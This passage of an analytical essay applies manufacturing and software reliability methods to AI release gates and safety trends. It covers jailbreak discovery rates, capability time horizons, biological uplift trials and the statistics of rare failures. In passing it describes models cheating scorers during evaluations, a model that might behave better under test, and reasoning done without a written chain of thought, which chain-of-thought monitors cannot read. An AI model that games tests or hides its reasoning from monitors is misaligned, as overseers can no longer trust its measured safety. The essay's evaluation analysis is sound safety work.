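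### Taguchi's loss function

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, objected to the idea that every item inside the specification limits is equally good. He proposed that loss grows with the square of the distance from the target:

L(y) = k(y − T)²

Here y is the measured value, T is the target, and k converts the squared distance into money.

Suppose a shaft should be 10 mm wide and the specification allows an error of 0.3 mm. If the loss is k times the square of the error, and k is $100 per square millimetre, an error of 0.1 mm causes a loss of $1, an error of 0.29 mm causes a loss of $8.41, and an error of 0.31 mm causes a loss of $9.61. An inspector with a pass-fail gauge would accept the first two shafts and reject the third, although the second is much more like the third than like the first.

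Applied to AI, this is an argument for developers to keep reducing a model's rate of harmful output after it passes a safety gate. Models with rates of 1% and 4.9% both pass a 5% gate, but if the target is zero, the second is much further from it and does far more harm. A trend metric lets people see whether the rate keeps falling.

The square is only an approximation and works best near the target. If every harmful answer does about the same damage, total harm grows in proportion to the rate of harmful answers, not its square. Some dangers may also increase abruptly, and a threshold would describe those better than a smooth curve. For example, a model that can plan nine of the ten steps needed to make a weapon may be of little use to a novice who can't manage the tenth, but a model that can plan all ten may be enough for the novice to succeed.

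Taguchi still used tolerances, but he derived them by comparing the loss with the cost of preventing it. If the factory can correct a shaft for $4, it should correct any shaft that is off by more than 0.2 mm, because beyond that point the loss exceeds $4. Similarly, AI developers could at least ask what level of harm would justify delaying a release by another month to work on a safeguard such as the filter.

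### Reliability growth

A new aircraft engine or radar usually breaks often in early tests. Engineers find the causes, fix them and test again, so the failure rate should fall. In the 1960s, James Duane of General Electric noticed that this improvement often follows a regular curve. Larry Crow, working for the US Army, later turned Duane's observation into a statistical model, in which the expected number of failures after t hours of testing is:

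N(t) = λt^β

λ sets the scale, and β shows whether the product is improving. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. If it equals 1, nothing is changing, and if it is above 1, the product is getting worse. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve:

λβt^(β−1)

Suppose a system fails 40 times in 1,000 hours and β is 0.6. The average rate is 40/1,000, or 0.040 failures an hour. The current rate is β times the average, or 0.6 × 0.040 = 0.024 failures an hour. The system failed once every 25 hours on average, but it now fails about once every 42 hours. The average overstates the current failure rate because it counts failures from faults that the engineers have since fixed.

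Test managers can use this curve to set release criteria. They set a limit on the finished product's failure rate, draw the curve they expect the rate to follow during testing, and mark the rate the product should reach by the end of each phase. If the failure rate is above the curve, they can extend the phase, put more people on the repairs or redesign a part. If it is still above the final limit when testing ends, they don't release the product.

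Engineers can also use the curve to estimate how long the remaining work will take. If the limit is 0.010 failures an hour, the system in the example will reach it after about 8,900 hours of testing, and engineers will have seen roughly 110 more failures by then. A manager who had promised delivery after 2,000 hours would know early on that the promise was unrealistic, because the failure rate at 2,000 hours would still be about 0.018.

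These estimates are uncertain because they rest on only 40 failures. Even if the model is correct, the current rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.015 to 0.037. A careful programme would compare the upper end of that range with the limit. If the limit were 0.030, the system would pass on the best estimate but fail on the upper end. AI developers face the same choice when they decide how large a safety margin to keep.

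The closest equivalent in AI is a search for jailbreaks. If testers find 40 in 1,000 hours and the developer fixes each one, the same calculation gives a current rate of one every 42 hours. This rate is more useful than a total count, and a developer could base a release criterion on it, such as fewer than one new jailbreak per 200 hours of expert effort.

But the testers have to keep trying equally hard. If the best ones leave after the first month, the rate will fall even if the filter hasn't improved. The fixes also have to remove the underlying weakness, not just block the wording a tester used. And a new model may have different weaknesses, so a developer can't simply extend the old model's curve to it.

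### Error budgets

Online services change continually, so their engineers can't finish testing and then release a final product. Google's engineers popularised a different rule, the error budget. A team sets a target for how reliable a service should be, then treats the failures that target permits as an allowance it can use up.

For example, a target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, which is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes. If two faulty updates cause outages of 20 and 25 minutes, the team has exceeded its error budget. It stops releasing new features and works on reliability until enough of the old failures have dropped out of the 30-day window. Urgent repairs can still go ahead.

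This is a gate whose criterion comes from a running total. It settles in advance an argument that developers, who want to move quickly, and operators, who want the service to stay up, would otherwise have at every release. The team can also track how fast it is using the budget. If it uses 30 minutes in the first ten days, it is on course to use 90 by the end of the month and should slow down well before the gate closes.

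Software teams use faster gates alongside such budgets. Dash0's *Quality Gates in Production* describes how the company, which sells monitoring software, replaced a manual checklist in October 2024. Its system now runs automated tests and checks for serious alerts before it sends an update to customers, one environment at a time. Dash0 went from one or two releases a week to between five and ten a day. Because some tests fail when nothing is wrong, it retries them three or five times. Retrying is sensible when engineers can quickly undo a bad update, but retrying an AI model's test for dangerous behaviour would make a false pass more likely.

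An error budget could work for some AI safeguards. A developer might require its misuse filters to run 99.9% of the time and stop releases when they fell short. The eleven-month gap in the biological filters on Anthropic's human feedback platforms would have used up more than 900 years' worth of that budget. But a team can't count downtime it hasn't noticed. Anthropic would have needed a separate check, such as sending a forbidden request every hour to see whether the filter blocked it.

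Applying an error budget directly to catastrophic harm would be a bad idea. A team with unspent budget may take more risk, which is reasonable for a video service that has been unusually reliable. But a developer shouldn't become less careful because its models haven't yet helped anyone attack a power grid.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These methods work best when failures are frequent enough to count. Shewhart could find an unusual month because defects turned up every month, and the growth curve in the example is based on 40 failures. If a model gives catastrophic help once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly find no failures, so that result is weak evidence about such a rare harm.

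Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. Dodge and Romig's calculations assume that an inspector never overlooks a defect. If weak elicitation reveals only half of a model's failures, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the chance that the model passes the 100-request test rises from 12% to 54%. Unlike a fuse, a model could also deliberately behave better under test, which would make the error larger still.

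Independence between test requests matters just as much. A test of 100 requests may consist of ten tricks, each worded ten ways. If the model falls for 5% of such tricks overall, and wording makes no difference, it has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of resisting all ten and passing. The developer learns about as much from these 100 requests as it would from ten independent ones. Attackers don't choose their requests at random either, and they will repeat whatever works.

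The process that makes AI models isn't very stable. Dodge and Romig wanted each batch to contain only items made under essentially the same conditions, and Shewhart's definition of control depends on past experience being a guide to the future. Successive AI models can differ in size, training data and training methods, and they may run in different harnesses. Control limits based on five earlier models could be nearly useless for the sixth. They are more likely to work for a single model over time, for example on the share of requests that a filter blocks each week, although an update or a new group of users could change conditions there too.

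The methods also rely on people being able to repair the damage. A factory can replace a faulty part and an online service can return to the previous version of its software, but nobody can recall open weights or undo the release of a pathogen. Dodge and Romig warned that sampling might be unsuitable for vital characteristics when a factory could inspect every item. A developer can't inspect every possible answer before release, but it can monitor every use afterwards, as OpenAI began to do with Astra's work as an agent, though it still has to stop a dangerous action before the action is complete.

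## What the measurement of progress suggests

Factories compare batches of the same product, whereas researchers who measure AI progress have to compare very different systems, often with tests that become too easy within a year or two. These researchers have learned a good deal about which measures a developer can plot over time and which will be misleading.

Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, sorted more than 125 papers on AI evaluation partly by what the evaluators wanted to find out. Some wanted comparisons, such as how much one generation of a system improves on the last. Others wanted assurance about when a system is reliable or how badly it could behave.

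These aims call for different tests. About 57% of the papers used benchmarks, which usually give every system the same tasks and report an average score. Because the conditions are constant, any difference in scores should come from the systems. Only 10% used evals, in which testers look for unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it, and pay particular attention to the worst cases. Burden and colleagues warn that a system may be unsafe even if an eval finds no flaws in it.

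Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 requests to two successive models, and ten of the requests are about growing pathogens. The old model gives 20 harmful answers, none of them about pathogens. The new one gives ten, and five of those are about pathogens. Someone deciding whether to release the new model should care much more about those five answers than about the apparent progress in the average rate, which has halved.

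A fixed test also gets worse at finding problems. The developer corrects whatever last year's attacks revealed, and the questions may leak into training data. Testers who are looking for the worst case have to keep inventing attacks, which makes their results hard to compare over time. A developer therefore probably needs two sets of tests, one that it keeps secret and unchanged to measure the trend and one that it renews for each release decision.

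### How a pass mark distorts a trend

Under the No Child Left Behind Act, American states judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored above a proficiency mark. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that this percentage misrepresents trends, gaps between groups, and changes in those gaps.

The distortion arises because most pupils score near the average. A small improvement therefore moves many pupils over a pass mark near the middle of the range, but very few over one far from the middle.

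Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average one standard deviation below group A's. The pass mark starts one standard deviation above group A's average, and both groups improve at the same pace.

| Improvement in both groups | Group A passing | Group B passing | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| 1 standard deviation | 50% | 16% | 34 points |
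| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 50% | 34 points |
| 3 standard deviations | 98% | 84% | 14 points |

The real gap never changes, but the gap in pass rates more than doubles and then closes again. With a different pass mark, the same scores would produce a different pattern. Ho proposed looking at the whole distribution instead.

An AI developer would have the same problem if it tracked the share of attackers its filter holds off for eight hours. That share might barely change as the typical attack time rose from one hour to three, then jump as that time rose from six hours to ten. Plotting the typical time would also show the earlier improvement.

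Pass marks can also change where people put their effort. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compares Chicago pupils tested after No Child Left Behind arrived in 2002, and after a similar local reform in 1996, with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. After both reforms, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest. The pass marks were stricter for some grades and years than for others, and the pattern of gains suggests that teachers shifted their effort towards pupils near the mark. Test scores can't show directly how teachers spent their time, but the same pattern after two separate reforms makes this explanation fairly convincing.

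Suppose an AI developer wants each of its filters to withstand a skilled attacker for eight hours. Its chemical filter lasts nine hours, its cyber filter seven and its biological filter one. If managers count how many filters pass, the team will spend the next month adding an hour to the cyber filter, although the biological filter is the more urgent problem. A gate that requires all three to pass would remove this incentive, because the team couldn't release the model until it had fixed the weakest filter.

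### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear in this way, a developer can't foresee them from a trend and has to rely on testing each model at a gate.

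In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from the choice of measure. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy jump as models grow, while underlying measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct token, improve smoothly. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as a basis for limits, is a smooth measure of this kind.

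Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every step right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy on each step is p, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 points of success on the whole task, and raising it to 0.95 adds another 25. A tester who scores only the whole task sees ability rise suddenly, but one who also scores the steps can calculate at 0.80 that ten more points of accuracy would roughly triple the success rate.

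The jump can still be harmful, since an attacker may need all ten steps. A developer should therefore use step-by-step accuracy to forecast and success on the whole task to decide whether the model passes. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. If it corrected half of them, a step-by-step accuracy of 0.80 would effectively become 0.90, and the model would already complete the whole task 35% of the time.

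Later work has only partly supported Schaeffer and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that smooth measures remove some of the jumps but that others persist. When researchers train the same kind of model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs acquiring the ability and others not. The average over many runs then rises gradually, but a developer usually can't afford to train its largest model many times, so it may see a sudden jump instead. Smooth measures are worth tracking because they often give warning, but a developer still has to test the finished model.

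### METR's time horizon

Long trends are rare in AI because tests become saturated: models score near the top, and the test no longer separates them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the harder replacement tests aren't comparable with the old ones, so their scores can't be combined into a long-term trend.

METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, which lets it combine simple software tasks of 1 to 30 seconds with research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

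Suppose doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of success. A model that succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks would then succeed on 33% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon would be four hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, on this scale, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours. The second figure is more than 1,400 times the first, an increase that no single percentage score could have shown.

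Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few failures to estimate the model's limit from. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Those ends are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR came to regard estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

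Cotra (2026), who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too low because of the Opus 4.6 result, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She also stressed that the newest estimates were much noisier than those of 2025, partly because researchers had often guessed how long the longest tasks take people instead of measuring it.

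The next problem was cheating, in which a model gets the scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated. A developer could make its trend look flat, steep or alarming by choosing among these figures, so it should fix the counting rule before the test. It should probably also track cheating separately, since a model that cheats more often is worrying regardless of its time horizon.

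Changing the tasks can also change the estimates for existing models, even though the models stay the same. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR rightly recalculated the older models' horizons. If it had only added new models to the old chart, readers would have mistaken part of the effect of the new test for progress in AI.

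In November, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores on these tasks can still rise a lot, but they depend on human judgement, which may change from year to year.

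A related measure saturated almost as soon as researchers had built it. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors with no reasoning to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. A developer that had planned its monitoring around that forecast would have had over a year less to prepare than it expected.

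### Whether the tasks resemble real work

A metric can show a steady trend and still measure the wrong thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that METR based its estimates of how long humans take on a very small, biased sample of people. METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task in the original set, no other agents are involved, and few tasks require the model to use a limited resource efficiently.

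OpenAI's measurements of its own research come closer to real work. *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Whether progress was faster on the shorter or longer tasks depends on the scale used. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points, but the longer ones improved by a larger factor, 2.7 compared with 2.

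Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the length of real tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would project. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, though four months is a short period. It matters less for some dangerous abilities. An attack on a browser either works or fails, much like a task that a computer can score, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need 80% reliability. However, real networks have defenders who respond, and most tests leave them out.

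METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which an AI system and a human achieve the same improvement. METR based it on a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The six AI models METR tested had horizons from $0 to $3,300. The measure registers small gains and has no maximum score, but the contest may run out of easy improvements. Entrants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, so a later model may face a harder problem than an earlier one.

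### A general index and particular dangers

Another way to avoid a ceiling is to combine many tests. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index, which uses all the available scores to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The index can estimate how much harder a new benchmark is than an old one from models that have taken both, such as a model that scores 88% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Later models' index scores can then keep rising after their scores on the old benchmark are close to the maximum.

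The index stayed near its trend in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024.

Cyber ability grew faster than expected over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It cut this to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded both trends. Task length would increase about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a company that used the first estimate to plan its defences a year ahead would have prepared for tasks about half as long as the second estimate implies.

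A developer that watched only the general index would therefore have missed developments in one of the most dangerous areas. An average over many skills is useful for showing whether AI as a whole is speeding up, but each dangerous ability needs to be tracked separately. The UK forecasts are also a reason to use trends to decide how soon to test again, but to base the release decision on the test result.

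The measured trend also depends on which models are included. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models and sometimes skips a release. But when METR investigated Anthropic's research, it also saw unreleased models, and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that people who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate hadn't changed, apart from a single step up at Claude Mythos, but the internal models made that argument untenable.

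The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic may or may not have crossed its doubled-progress threshold, although Cotra thinks it has. A developer that wants to catch runaway acceleration early should compare the upper end of the interval with its threshold.

### Safety scores that follow capability

The measures discussed so far are of capability. A developer might plot scores on safety benchmarks to show that its models are getting safer, but these scores can rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with both general ability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

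One remedy is to compare a model's safety score with the score expected from its general ability. Suppose that among earlier models, each extra point on an index of general ability went with one extra point on a safety test, and that a model at 150 on the index scored 80 on the test. If a new model at 160 scores 87, it has gained seven points when the expected gain was ten, so the developer has no grounds for crediting the improvement to its new safety training. This comparison requires enough similar models to estimate the relationship, and with only four or five, a three-point shortfall could easily be noise.

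A release decision should depend on the risk that remains, whatever lowered it. If a more capable model gives fewer dangerous answers because it understands requests better, its users are safer. But the same understanding may make the model more useful to someone who gets past its refusals, so a score that rises with capability doesn't show whether the developer's safeguards are keeping up with the risks they have to contain. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to pursue goals that researchers can separate from general progress for much the same reason.

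### Building a safety trend

A developer can track safety over time by measuring how many expert hours it takes to break a misuse filter, as long as the attackers in each test have similar skill and pay and try to extract the same kind of answer. The developer should compare ratios instead of differences, because going from one hour to two doubles the attacker's work, while going from 99 to 100 adds only about 1%.

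The test also needs to be long enough to tell strong filters apart. If testers stop after 100 hours, a filter that would have lasted 110 hours gets the same result as one that would have lasted 1,000. The developer should then report "at least 100 hours" and pay for a longer test next time. Averaging the result in as exactly 100 would hide any later decline.

Keeping the measure independent of capability is harder, because attackers can use AI models that improve every few months. The developer can correct for this by retesting the old filter alongside the new one. Suppose the old filter lasted 40 hours last year. This year's attackers, with better AI tools, break it in 20 hours and the new filter in 30. Against the same attackers, the new filter lasts 50% longer, so the safety team's work has helped. But attackers now need only 30 hours to get past the current filter, down from 40 last year,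 and the person who signs off on the release should give more weight to that drop.

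## What tests can establish about dangerous capabilities and rare harms

A gate needs evidence about which side of a threshold a model is on, and a trend metric needs evidence that one model differs from the last. This evidence is hard to get for abilities such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, which show up fully only in slow experiments with people. It is also hard to get for failures so rare that a test of any practical size will probably miss them.

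### The uncertain zone around a threshold

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be well below the weapons threshold for its ASL-3 safeguards, although the model showed some improvement on proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of the work of making a biological weapon. The company decided to prepare the stronger safeguards for its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them.

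The next top model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards but couldn't rule out that it did. Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 as a precaution and left open the possibility of switching them off again.

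Anthropic could therefore rank its models more confidently than it could judge whether they had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly on 3.7 Sonnet, while Opus 4 was substantially more capable in the relevant areas.

Anthropic also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. This is to be expected statistically, because the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. A developer therefore needs four times as many trials to resolve a gap half as large.

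The question was still open when Karnofsky wrote, more than nine months later. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But a model that answers virology questions correctly may still be unable to guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work, so passing the quick tests isn't strong evidence of high risk either.

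Experiments with people are more informative, but small ones don't establish much. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested the Claude 4 models by giving groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed.

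Suppose the graders had passed or failed each plan, and that 3 of 9 people passed without the model and 6 of 9 passed with it. The success rate would be twice as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 17% of the time.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the biological question comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

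The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

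Other results favoured the models. Among people with AI models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the people with AI models reached the step.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the models made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

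In the earlier example based on the method of Koessler and colleagues, the regulator set its capability threshold at the point where a model makes a group 50% more likely to succeed. If we generously assume that the trial's estimate applies to a whole weapons project, the models fall just below that threshold. But the interval around the estimate extends far above and below the threshold, so neither a developer nor a critic could use this result to show which side the models were on.

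How useful a test is depends partly on how far the model is from the threshold. If the regulator had been worried only about a model that made success five times as likely, the trial's result would be fairly good evidence that these models, used by these people, weren't that dangerous.

A much larger trial could have narrowed the interval. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. A trial this size would have had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group.

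A larger trial would probably also take longer, and new models were already coming out faster than this trial could test them. The participants mostly used models that were available in June 2025. They got GPT-5 when the trial was almost three-quarters over and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final days. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

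The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture for analysis. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. These differences bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody knows which matters more.

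When it announced version 3 of its policy, Anthropic said it had supported this trial. Karnofsky's essay, published the same day, mentions a well-resourced randomized trial with results still to come. He probably meant the same trial, although the paper by Hong and colleagues is dated six days before his essay.

### Knowledge, skill and the trend in uplift

Computer-based tests alone would have led a developer to a different conclusion. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by about four. The 95% interval for that multiple runs from 2.6 to 6.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. The models helped much more with answering questions and writing code than they were shown to help with laboratory work.

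One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by watching and doing. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the explanation doesn't fit every task. Growing cells requires a lot of tacit skill, yet more than half of the people without AI models managed it. The models struggled with assembling DNA, often giving the wrong sequences and materials, which is a failure of knowledge. Later models could correct these errors even if users' practical skills didn't improve.

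Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. One determined person's success is weak evidence of how most people would perform, but a gate against catastrophic misuse has to account for unusually determined people. The cell-growing result also gives their argument some support.

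The laboratory trial would also be hard to use as the first point in a trend. If someone repeated it with newer models and the same precision, the new estimate would have to be about 3.5-fold before anyone could be 95% confident that uplift had risen from 1.4-fold. Two such trials would probably fail to establish a real increase from 1.4-fold to 2.5-fold, even though an increase of that size would matter a great deal.

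The 22 steps are more promising as a trend metric, because they measure how far people get even when they don't complete the whole task. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress. A developer could run cheap, precise computer-based tests frequently and an occasional laboratory trial to check whether the scores still correspond to what people can do.

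### Harms too rare to see in a test

Rare harms pose a different problem. A developer may know exactly what a failure looks like and still never see one before release.

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure, and p is its true failure rate. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

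(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible with a million uses a day |
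|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | About 1 a year |

Ten thousand clean tests sound reassuring, but they are compatible with up to 300 failures a day. The true number could also be zero.

The calculation assumes that daily use resembles the test. If the test consists of requests for help with weapons, and only 100 of the million daily uses are such requests, the bound falls from 300 failures a day to 0.03, or about 11 a year. That rate would still be terrible if each failure gave someone working instructions for a pathogen, though it would be excellent for a minor harm such as rude answers.

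Engineers faced this problem when software began to control aircraft. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that someone who has watched a program run without failure, and has no other reason to trust it, should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failure.

The same reasoning applies to requests. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before testing, the chance that the next m requests are clean (free of failures) after n clean tests is about n/(n + m). After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of a clean day with a million requests is 10,000/1,010,000, or about 1%. To be 99% confident of one clean day, the developer would need 99 million clean tests.

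This looks much more pessimistic than the rule of three because it starts by assuming that all failure rates are equally plausible, which makes it very unlikely, before testing, that a model fails less than once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone cannot justify extreme confidence in software. The remaining confidence has to come from other evidence, such as how the engineers designed the system, and that evidence is rarely strong enough either.

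Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show with 95% confidence that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

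AI developers have an advantage here because they can run enormous numbers of tests in parallel, but they still have to score the results. If an automated scorer wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, a billion tests will produce 1,000 false alarms for people to check. If the scorer misses half of the real failures, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one.

Adding layers of protection doesn't easily avoid the problem, because the layers may fail together. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 and a separate monitor also misses one in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one request in a million gets past both. But the same disguise may get a request past both. If the monitor misses a tenth of the requests that beat the filter, one in 10,000 gets through, which is 100 times as many. Butler and Finelli made this objection to running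 several separately written versions of a program. They argued that engineers couldn't assume the versions would fail independently, and that proving it would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

Clean test results from successive models don't provide a useful trend. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses and its successor fails once in 10,000. The successor fails 100 times as often, but it still has about a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If both models pass, their identical scores will make performance look steady.

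### Forecasting failures from near misses

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if someone sends the same request 1,000 times, because its answers vary at random. The researchers define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour.

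Developers can estimate the probability that a request will produce a harmful answer by collecting many answers to it, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. As the number of requests grows, someone is more likely to send one that is especially likely to produce a harmful answer.

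Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a fairly regular way as the number of requests grows. They convert each request's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points tend to fall on a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

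Suppose that among 100 requests, the one most likely to produce a harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and that among 1,000 requests, the most likely one has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from six to four. Under the straight-line rule, each further tenfold increase in requests reduces the remaining number by a third.

| Number of requests | Chance that the best one works |
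|---|---|
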